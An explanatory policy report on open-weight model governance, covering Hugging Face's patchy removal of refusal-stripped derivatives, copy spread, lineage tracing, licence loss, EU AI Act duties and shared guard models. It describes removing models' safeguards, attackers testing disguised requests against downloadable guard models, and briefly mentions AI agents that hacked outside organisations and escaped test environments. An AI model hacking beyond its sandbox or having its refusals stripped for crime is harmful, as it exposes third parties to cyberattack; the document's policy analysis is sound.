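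Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule, since the person removing them may have another purpose. The policy also lets Hugging Face act case by case on models outside its listed categories. ConductAtlas' analysis of the terms, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, notes that this clause doesn't define the criteria or the process.

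In early October, Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro and another GLM-5.3 derivative modified to remove refusals, which people could download after accepting conditions. The creator claimed that this second GLM-5.3 derivative refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

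Other creators' models for offensive hacking had also remained available. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative said they had tested it by having it produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

A model's stated purpose doesn't explain these decisions by Hugging Face, because several models that openly advertised the forbidden purpose were still available. Perhaps the company acts mainly on complaints and nobody had complained about those models. If it did judge models by their stated purpose, an uploader could get around the rule by keeping the same weights and writing a blander description.

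Hugging Face's enforcement has been patchy in easier cases too. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the site hosted dozens of models made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. Their file names made this purpose clear, and the content policy forbade it, so they didn't require the difficult judgement that a general-purpose model without refusals does.

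### Should a platform host them?

People who make these models deny that the models are weapons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals and calls them censorship, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, responsibility lies with the person who asks the question.

Security professionals are more worried. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called the models "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he thinks distributing finished models to everyone is different, and that somebody needs to talk to Hugging Face about it. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how abliteration works, said he felt "a bit torn".

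Hugging Face has its own reasons to value models that don't refuse security work. Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026), a post on Hugging Face's site, explains that hosted models were no help with the company's July breach because the work required submitting large amounts of real attack material.

That experience is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for hosting versions without refusals. In a July assessment, CAISI found that the unmodified GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, never refused to build an exploit when the request stated no criminal purpose. Many defenders can therefore probably do their work with an original model. Researchers who measure what a model can do without its refusals need modified versions, but they generally have the skill to make their own.

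Models are also harder to moderate than pictures because a model's output depends on what each user asks for. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that the potential for harmful output grows as models become able to produce more kinds of content. This difficulty is a fair excuse for slow decisions about general-purpose models, but not for leaving up a model whose description advertises a use that the policy bans.

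### What a removal achieves

By the time a platform removes a model, other people have often copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or roughly nine each.

Suppose a model has *k* public copies and the platform finds and removes each one with probability *q*. If the removals are independent,

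*chance that no public copy remains = qᵏ*

If *q* is 0.9, the chance is 90% for one copy but only 35% for ten. The platform cannot reach private copies or copies on other sites.

Users may also organise to preserve models that a platform bans. Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users coordinated on a chat service, downloaded the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

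Acting against the accounts that make the copies might do more. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, while more than a thousand accounts produced the originals. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, though 10a Labs says those models survive elsewhere. Another account has converted more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary ones, so closing it would inconvenience many people who have no interest in uncensored models. Much of the copying is automated, and someone else could probably take it over.

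Removal can still make a model harder to find and install, and convenience seems to matter a good deal. New applications built on models without safeguards rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the new tool increased the supply of models, and it coincided with the growth of a service that lets people install a model with one command. The timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the rise, but it fits Woodward's view that easy distribution adds to the risk. A platform would achieve most by acting within days of an upload, before people make many copies.

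Gomes argues that closing access to open weights moves the security problem into "less visible and less governable spaces". Banning derivatives from a large public site could do the same on a smaller scale. Researchers can count models without safeguards on Hugging Face because uploaders label them openly, but a strict ban would give uploaders good reason to drop the labels or leave. Losing that visibility seems acceptable for the sake of removing models marketed for crime, but less clearly so for uncensored chatbots.

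Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives the platform an owner with commercial reasons to keep it permissive, since Nvidia sells chips and people who run models themselves need them. Nvidia also helped lead a successful campaign in defence of open models, after which the US government apparently left them out of its reviews of AI risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. But Nvidia also has far more money for moderation than Hugging Face had alone, and more to lose from a scandal. There is no public evidence so far that the purchase has changed which models stay on the platform.

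### How to trace a derivative

Finding out which models share a fault, or which licence applies to them, requires knowing where each model came from. The simplest method is to rely on the uploader's account. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag a model with its parent, and researchers have used these tags to draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps about two million models and finds that their descriptions get shorter over the generations.

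Such a map has gaps wherever an uploader left out the tag. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 40.0% of model publishers and 45.3% of model users named undocumented parent models as a barrier to tracing. An uploader can also hide a model's origin by entering a false one.

A fingerprint is a set of measurements that tends to stay similar within a model family, such as patterns in the weights or in the answers to chosen questions. An investigator can compare an unknown model's fingerprint with those of known models to find the closest match, without relying on the uploader's honesty. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses this approach to fill in details that uploaders omitted. Heavy retraining or merging can make a fingerprint harder to match. A model trained on another model's answers may also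 resemble it without containing any of its weights.

A close match shows that two models are related, but not which came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to find out. Fine-tuning a model on a text makes the model rate that text as more probable, and a derivative should inherit this change. For a model *M* and a set of texts *D*, the change is

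*gain(M, D) = log p_M(D) − log p_base(D)*

where *p* is the probability that a model assigns to the texts and "base" is the common ancestor. Imagine that one firm fine-tunes a model on contracts, and a second firm takes the result and fine-tunes it again on medical notes. The second firm's model should show a gain on both contracts and medical notes. The first firm's model should show a gain only on contracts, so it must be the parent.

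The comparison is easiest for someone who has the fine-tuning data, which is often unavailable. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). It would probably also be hard to tell an abliterated model from its parent with this method, since both were trained on the same texts. Long retraining could also weaken the inherited gains.

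To help trace copies of a model, a developer can add a watermark before release, which is a hidden pattern in the weights or answers that the developer can detect. Fine-tuning and compression may weaken it, and an attacker who discovers it can try to train it away. Some text watermarks come from the software that chooses each word, not from the weights, so they disappear when a user runs the model with different software.

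These methods all require access to the modified model or some of its output, so they cannot detect a copy that stays on a private machine and whose output never becomes public.

### How restrictions on use get lost

Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. A fine-tuned model keeps the original's abilities, but each new uploader has to state the licence again.

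In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 2,142,823 model pages from Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between parent models and their derivatives. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on use, following them for up to ten steps.

The share of descendants that still showed such restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. For a model *h* steps from the original, the fitted curve is roughly

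*share still showing restrictions = 2^(−h/1.31)*

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

The researchers also asked whether an outsider could work out from public information which rules applied to a model. They counted a model as undeterminable if its own licence or an ancestor's was missing or unrecognisable, or if it merged parents with conflicting terms without resolving the conflict. Outsiders could determine the rules for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share was higher at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon", the depth at which at least 80% of models are undeterminable.

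The information lost at the first step probably matters more than the horizon. Most derivatives are only a few steps from an original, and 62% of the direct ones already lacked the information an outsider would need. Legal obligations still apply when this information is missing, but they are hard to discover and harder to enforce.

Licence terms persist better in ordinary software than in models. Xu and colleagues scored licences on PyPI, the main library of Python packages, from 0 to 1 for strictness. Starting with packages under the strictest licences, they followed the chain of packages that depended on them. The average score fell to 0.53 after one step, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42. The comparison is rough because these licences mostly concern sharing source code, not harmful uses. The researchers attribute the difference to software packages listing their dependencies in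 a machine-readable form.

Nearly all the remaining restrictions on use disappear when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that licences with such restrictions survived that step in 0.4% of cases, and *Don't Trust the Label* puts the figure at 4.2%. Many models have no restrictions on use to begin with. In the sample of leading models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 17.8% had custom licences with rules on use, and Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate policy.

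Xu and colleagues simulated two ways Hugging Face could slow the loss. In the first, the platform fills in a missing licence from the model's ancestors. This had no effect on the horizon when the platform corrected fewer than half of the missing licences, because many families contain no ancestor with a usable licence. In the second, the platform gives every model it targets a licence, and treats the model as restricted if there is nothing to inherit. Correcting half of the missing licences this way moved the horizon to 8.5 steps on average. Correcting three quarters moved it to about 20, though individual simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30.

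The second rule works partly by definition, since a default label settles which terms apply even where the original developer intended no restriction. It would still help a company that wants to follow the rules and can't find them, but it would do nothing about people who ignore licences.

### Whether safety fixes reach derivatives

Fixing a fault in a parent model does not change its derivatives, because each has its own weights. The derivatives may well have inherited the fault. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a 2025 finding that attack prompts developed on a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts developed on unrelated models do.

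For a fix to reach the users of a derivative, several people have to act:

1. The parent's developer publishes a corrected version and explains the fault.
2. The derivative's maker learns of the fault and recognises that the derivative is affected.
3. The maker either repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected parent or repairs the derivative directly, then tests and publishes the result.
4. Users replace their copies.

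Finding the models affected by a flaw often depends on documentation. People surveyed for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* said that when they discovered a flaw in a model they had built on, they checked documentation to find out which of their own models it affected. This fails when nobody recorded the parent model. Model users wanted the platform to require a standard description and a declaration of each model's parents. If these declarations were reliable, Hugging Face could automatically warn the makers of affected derivatives.

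Tools exist for the third step. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for measuring and repairing safety lost in fine-tuning. It is intended for whoever did the fine-tuning, who is best placed to make the repair. Its tests used one short round of lightweight fine-tuning, and its developers don't know whether repairs last through repeated rounds. Repeating the original fine-tuning on a corrected parent model avoids that uncertainty but costs more. A hobbyist who published one model two years ago is unlikely to do either. Among the producers that 10a Labs studied, 61% had published only one model. The producers in that study had removed the safeguards on purpose, so they would not want a safety fix.

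Nobody appears to have measured how many users of an open-weight model switch to a corrected version. Researchers could get a rough indication by comparing weekly downloads of the old and new versions, but a fall in downloads of the old version would show only that fewer people were fetching new copies of it. Some companies' systems download the latest files from Hugging Face each time they start, so they would get a correction without anyone deciding to install it. Companies that keep their own copy, often because they want the model to stay the same, would go on using the faulty version, and Hugging Face's records would not show this.

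## The EU AI Act and responsibility for modified models

A safety fix reaches users of a modified model only if someone passes it on, so it matters whether the law makes anyone responsible for doing so. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has some of the most detailed rules on the subject. It places most duties on the company that first publishes a model and very few on the people who modify it.

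### Who controls what

Suppose a company publishes a model, and a hobbyist removes its refusals and uploads the result to Hugging Face. A small firm then builds a chatbot on that version, and a customer uses the chatbot to write a scam. The company, the hobbyist, Hugging Face, the firm and the customer each controlled a different part of what happened.

| Party | What it can control | Position under the AI Act |
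|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, safety training, tests, the decision to publish | Provider of the model |
| Modifier | Changes to the weights, tests of the result, the published description | Provider only if the change is significant |
| Hosting platform | Which files stay available, what uploaders must declare | Not the provider of models that others upload |
| Deployer (the firm with the chatbot) | Filters, instructions, connected tools, customer accounts | Duties depend on the product and its use |
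| User | The request and what happens to the answer | Mostly outside the Act, but subject to criminal law |

A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a model uploaded to someone else's repository is the uploader, not the repository's owner. The Act's rules for providers therefore don't oblige Hugging Face to vet uploads, and whether it removes a model depends largely on its own content policy.

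### What the Act requires of model developers

These rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission, the EU's executive body, generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations, so some models that run on a laptop qualify.

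The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the basic duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

None of these duties requires a model to refuse anything. The developer of a free and open-source model is exempt from the first, second and last if it makes no money from the model and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

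Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so a research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to buy a separate licence. A developer may still check users' identities, if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, and may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights.

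### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act has stricter rules for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations.

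Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Protecting against theft serves no purpose once the developer publishes the weights, but the other duties still matter.

The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. EU lawmakers gave two reasons for the exemption: open models support research and business, and publishing a model already provides much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to achieve. Neither benefit makes a model less useful for a cyberattack, and publishing the weights removes the controls a host could have used to limit the harm.

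The 10²⁵ threshold is a crude test of danger. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, since a model may gain strong hacking skills with less training. The Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it.

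The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's requirements. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only formal European standards could create one, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

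For open-weight models, the Code concentrates on work before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code acknowledges how hard misuse is to monitor after release, and instead encourages developers to build in safeguards, document the model and warn the companies that will use it.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so the extension does not apply to it.

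The Commission's AI Office could not punish violations in the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can now demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

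The AI Omnibus, an amending law, left these powers in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When a company builds on someone else's open-weight model, national authorities usually supervise the product.

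The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received a request but that the Commission did not publish the full list, so outsiders can't tell how many open-weight developers were on it.

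By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models not yet on the market. The question matters less for published weights, because uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market.

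According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. A recall would be much harder to carry out for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. OpenAI or Anthropic could comply by switching off a hosted model, but Z.ai could remove only its own copy of GLM-5.3. The prospect of a fine may still influence a developer's decision before release.

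### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indication of such a change, so a modifier generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

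A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is

*operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens*

Active weights are the ones a model uses for each token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total. For a model with 40 billion active weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

- **Original training:** 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations
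- **The one-third line:** 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to training on another 5 trillion tokens
- **Removing the safeguards with 100,000 tokens:** 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

Removing the safeguards takes one 50-millionth of the threshold compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10²³ operations, which is still more than a million times what the removal takes. Abliteration involves no further training.

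Even far more ambitious attacks use too little computing power to make the attacker a provider. The most thorough attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, which were meant to teach filtered models the missing biology, used about a six-hundredth of the threshold. The $1 million attack that OpenAI imagined on gpt-oss would also have stayed well below it.

Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot", because the most dangerous modifications need the least computing power. The Commission set the threshold high to spare ordinary firms that fine-tune models from the duties of a provider. A low threshold would have imposed those duties on thousands of them. But regulators can't use computing power to distinguish a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its notes from someone who removes a model's refusals so that criminals can use it.

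The guidelines may allow action against the second person, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and someone who strips the safeguards from a very capable model has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible, since it states that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

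If the Commission did treat that person as a provider, their duties would be narrower than the original developer's. They would have to document only their changes and any new training data. For a model with systemic risk, they would also have to notify the Commission and carry out the safety duties. Someone who uploads models under a pseudonym is unlikely to do any of this. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which could exclude a hobbyist.

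### Who answers for smaller changes

Responsibility is unclear for modifications below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that the original provider probably remains responsible for the modified model's compliance. An exception may apply when the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name, as uploaders on Hugging Face usually do. If so, many modifiers could be responsible without having made a significant change, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's wish to exempt most of them.

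A provider is supposed to keep its documentation current, but the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider what they have changed. Orrick's lawyers suggest that developers use contracts to require customers to report their modifications, submit to audits and cover any fines they cause. A developer can negotiate such terms when it licenses its model to known firms, but not when anyone can download the weights, because it doesn't know who the users are. It might also lose its open-source exemption if the terms are strict.

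With a hosted model, the original developer is more likely to count as the modifier. The Commission says control over the weights may be important in deciding who made a change, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example.

### Other rules that could reach the modifier

Someone who removes safeguards may avoid the duties of a model provider but still break other rules. If they build the modified model into a product, they become responsible for that product. The Act prohibits certain products, and on 2 December 2026 the Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. This ban applies regardless of how much computing power anyone used, but it covers AI systems, and it isn't clear whether model weights alone count as one.

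Criminal law applies to anyone who knowingly helps with a crime. A 2013 EU directive also requires member states to punish people who distribute a computer program designed or adapted mainly for breaking into computers, if they intend others to use it that way. The makers of GLM-5.3 derivatives advertised for offensive hacking might be covered by these laws if a court accepted that a model is a program. Someone who publishes a general-purpose model without refusals would be much harder to prosecute, because their intent would be difficult to prove.

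The original developer could also sue someone who breaches its licence, but it would first have to find them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, gives the developer almost nothing to enforce.

### Product liability from December 2026

The AI Act lets authorities punish a company, but it doesn't give an injured person compensation. Injured people can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. They have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

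The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a patient injured by a defective AI product might have a case, but a company whose files were destroyed by ransomware would have to rely on other laws.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model without charge is normally not liable for its defects. A firm that builds the same model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including the model. It is less certain how courts will treat a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, since a free download can still be part of a commercial activity.

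Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability. The one-third threshold does not apply here, because the European Commission's guidelines do not cover liability law. A company that sold access to a model after removing its safeguards could therefore be liable, however little training the removal took. A hobbyist who gave the same model away would probably fall outside both the Act's duties for providers and the Directive.

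Gomes argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to act that technical safeguards alone cannot provide, but he accepts that it has little effect on non-commercial misuse. Liability is also hard to establish when criminals cause the harm. The victim would have to show that the potential for misuse made the model defective, and then trace the attack to that model, which is nearly impossible with private copies.

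### China and the United States

China and the United States put less emphasis on legal duties specific to open weights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is a set of recommendations. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the national standards committee TC260 has advised open-source developers and communities to agree on clearer rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security obligations. Such rules would give platforms and communities a larger role than the EU's provider rules do, but TC260's advice is not backed by fines like those the Commission can impose.

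The American federal framework for reviewing advanced models before release is formally voluntary, and it apparently excludes open-weight models. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that American safety policy relies on developers keeping control of their models. In August, seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, so developers control a shrinking share of the models people use.

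The EU can apply its rules to foreign developers that make models available in the EU, but a developer can avoid becoming a model's provider by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on duties it may be poorly equipped to carry out.

### Should the developer answer for harm, or the modifier?

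The main argument for holding the original developer responsible is that only the developer can act before the weights are public, including by deciding not to publish them. A developer is also easier to find than thousands of anonymous modifiers, and usually has more money to pay compensation.

The developer can also foresee that people will remove the safeguards. One reason the Commission gives for making large-scale modifiers responsible is that the original provider can't reasonably predict how their changes will affect systemic risk. A developer can't use that reasoning to avoid considering the removal of refusals, which OpenAI anticipated before it published gpt-oss.

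Özcan and colleagues add that without common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Binding duties on developers would make it harder for the least careful company to set the standard for everyone.

The main objection to holding developers responsible for modified models is that they would be liable for the actions of people they can neither monitor nor stop. Unlimited liability could end open releases by universities and small companies while large companies continued to host models for profit. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere. His argument is strongest for restrictions in a single country. The EU's duties apply to every provider on its market, although enforcing them against a company with no European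 business would be difficult.

Modifiers and deployers make choices that the original developer can't control. A modifier who removes refusals does so deliberately. A deployer knows who its customers are and decides whether the model can run code or open files. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions. The deployer sets those permissions, so it is usually the only party that can limit them for a particular use.

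But deployers often lack the information to use that control well. A small firm may not know that someone has weakened its model's refusals. Making the firm fully responsible would give it a reason to test the model, but it still wouldn't know what the original developer had found. Whoever modified the model may be anonymous and have no money.

The parties could share responsibility according to what each could have prevented. The developer would be responsible for publishing the model, since it should have measured how dangerous the model is without safeguards. A deployer would be responsible for using a model without suitable tests and controls, and a modifier for deliberately removing safeguards, however little computing power that took. The EU's rules already partly cover developers and deployers. To cover modifiers, the Commission could state that removing the safeguards of a model with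 systemic risk counts as a significant change. Authorities would then have a clearer case against companies that sell such modified models, but anonymous hobbyists would remain mostly out of reach.

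## Who pays: shared safety tools for open-weight models

A deployer responsible for testing and controlling a model also has to pay for that work. The provider of a hosted service can use revenue from the model to pay for filters, testers and investigators. The developer of a downloaded model may earn nothing when someone uses it, and each organisation that runs a copy pays for its own protection.

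Companies other than the developer can make money from an open-weight model. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and American companies such as Fireworks sell access to Kimi K3. Moonshot receives none of that income unless a licence or contract requires payment.

Publishing the weights also multiplies the work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that the companies that adapt, host and deploy a model each need their own internal processes, because the developer's controls don't travel with the weights. Suppose it costs *F* a year to keep safeguards tested and up to date, plus *c* for each request. A single host with *N* requests pays *F + cN*. If *k* organisations handle the same requests separately, together they pay

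*kF + cN*

The difference, *(k − 1)F*, is the cost of duplicated work. Shared tools can reduce it if someone pays to maintain them.

### What Anthropic and Z.ai can afford

Sacra puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, about 44 times the $105 million that CAISI gives for Z.ai. Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, but another doubling would bring it to only $210 million for all of 2026.

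Anthropic has also raised far more from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand before the company went public. The Associated Press reported that the share sale in November came to about $81 billion. Anthropic may not have received all of it, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provided for existing shareholders to sell some of their shares. Much of the money is already committed to purchases and leases, many of them for computing, which require Anthropic to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026.

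Z.ai can raise money too. Investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and at $65 billion by 17 July. A high share price makes it easier to raise cash by selling new shares, and the company plans a second listing in Shanghai.

We can't tell from these figures what either company spends on safeguards. Sacra's summary of Anthropic's accounts lists $18.8 billion for computing and infrastructure over nine months but gives no separate figure for safety, and neither does CAISI's short profile of Z.ai. The companies' full accounts may contain more detail. Even published figures would be hard to compare, because one company might count refusal training as safety spending and another as product development.

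Readers would also learn little about results from spending figures. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results. He wants the company to publish a second document on the risks its products pose to other people.

A rich company can still have poor safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence in mid-2025 that either Meta or Alibaba had tested its open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A host also gives up income when it enforces its rules. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is at least 15 times Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025. Some of those customers may have broken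 a commercial term without doing anything dangerous.

Safeguards can also put off honest customers. Mowshowitz mentions the data-retention rules for Anthropic's Fable models as one reason the company grew more slowly in the third quarter.

### Guard models that anyone can download

The main shared tools differ in what they provide and in how secure their funding is.

| Tool | What it provides | Who pays | For how long | Who updates it |
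|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | A guard model with a ready-made list of harms | Meta | As long as Meta chooses | Meta |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A guard model that applies the deployer's own rules | OpenAI | As long as OpenAI chooses | OpenAI |
| ROOST | Software for reviewing content and investigating abuse | Technology companies and foundations | Four years of initial funding, from 2025 | ROOST and outside contributors |
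| Open Secure AI Alliance | Tools for testing and securing AI agents | Members contribute tools; no budget announced | No term announced | No overall maintainer announced |

Deployers can use Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard instead of training their own guard model. Llama Guard comes with Meta's categories of harm, which a deployer can use as a starting point. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer writes its own policy, and the model reasons about whether a message breaks it. A hospital could allow frank questions about overdoses that a school would want to block, and could later change its policy by editing the text, without retraining the model.

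Writing a good policy still takes expertise. OpenAI had a panel of advisers for its GPT-5.5 cyber rules, and few small firms could assemble one. Deployers in the same industry could share their policies and test cases, which would probably help them as much as sharing the guard model.

Attackers can download a published guard model too. They can test different ways of disguising a harmful request on their own machines until one gets past the model, then use it against a service that relies on the same model. When researchers find a weakness, somebody has to train a corrected version, and every deployer has to install it.

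Meta and OpenAI can stop producing new versions of their guard models whenever their priorities change. A skilled deployer could then fine-tune the old version on its own, but would need examples of new attacks. A large host collects these from millions of users, while a small deployer sees only the attacks on its own service.

### ROOST

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a nonprofit that offers free safety software to online platforms and other organisations. It worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) describes the nonprofit's two other main tools. Osprey, which Discord donated, helps staff investigate abuse and respond to incidents. Coop, which ROOST acquired from a company called Cove, lets human reviewers judge flagged material and report child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

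These tools suit a deployer that has to review what its guard model flags. ROOST has focused on child safety and online platforms, so its work is less useful to a deployer worried about hacking or biological weapons.

When ROOST launched in February 2025, it announced more than $27 million in funding for its first four years (*Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative*, 2025). The founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, Eric Schmidt and the Knight Foundation. François's *Launching ROOST* gives the initial funding as $28 million. Both figures come to about $7 million a year. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure roughly every two and a half hours.

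ROOST also does maintenance, which other funders often neglect. It has revived abandoned projects, and it offers to help organisations that publish safety tools keep them maintained and usable. It continued work on Osprey after Discord donated it, and released version 1.0. ROOST's initial funding runs out around the beginning of 2029, but organisations that depend on these tools will still need them after that.

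Free software still needs staff to run it. In 2025 ROOST consulted thousands of people who work in online safety, and François reports that small and medium-sized teams repeatedly described themselves as overloaded. Such a team may not have time to install a free tool, let alone keep it up to date.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after signing a letter with dozens of other companies in support of open-weight AI. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI added their names to it over the weekend, but Anthropic did not.

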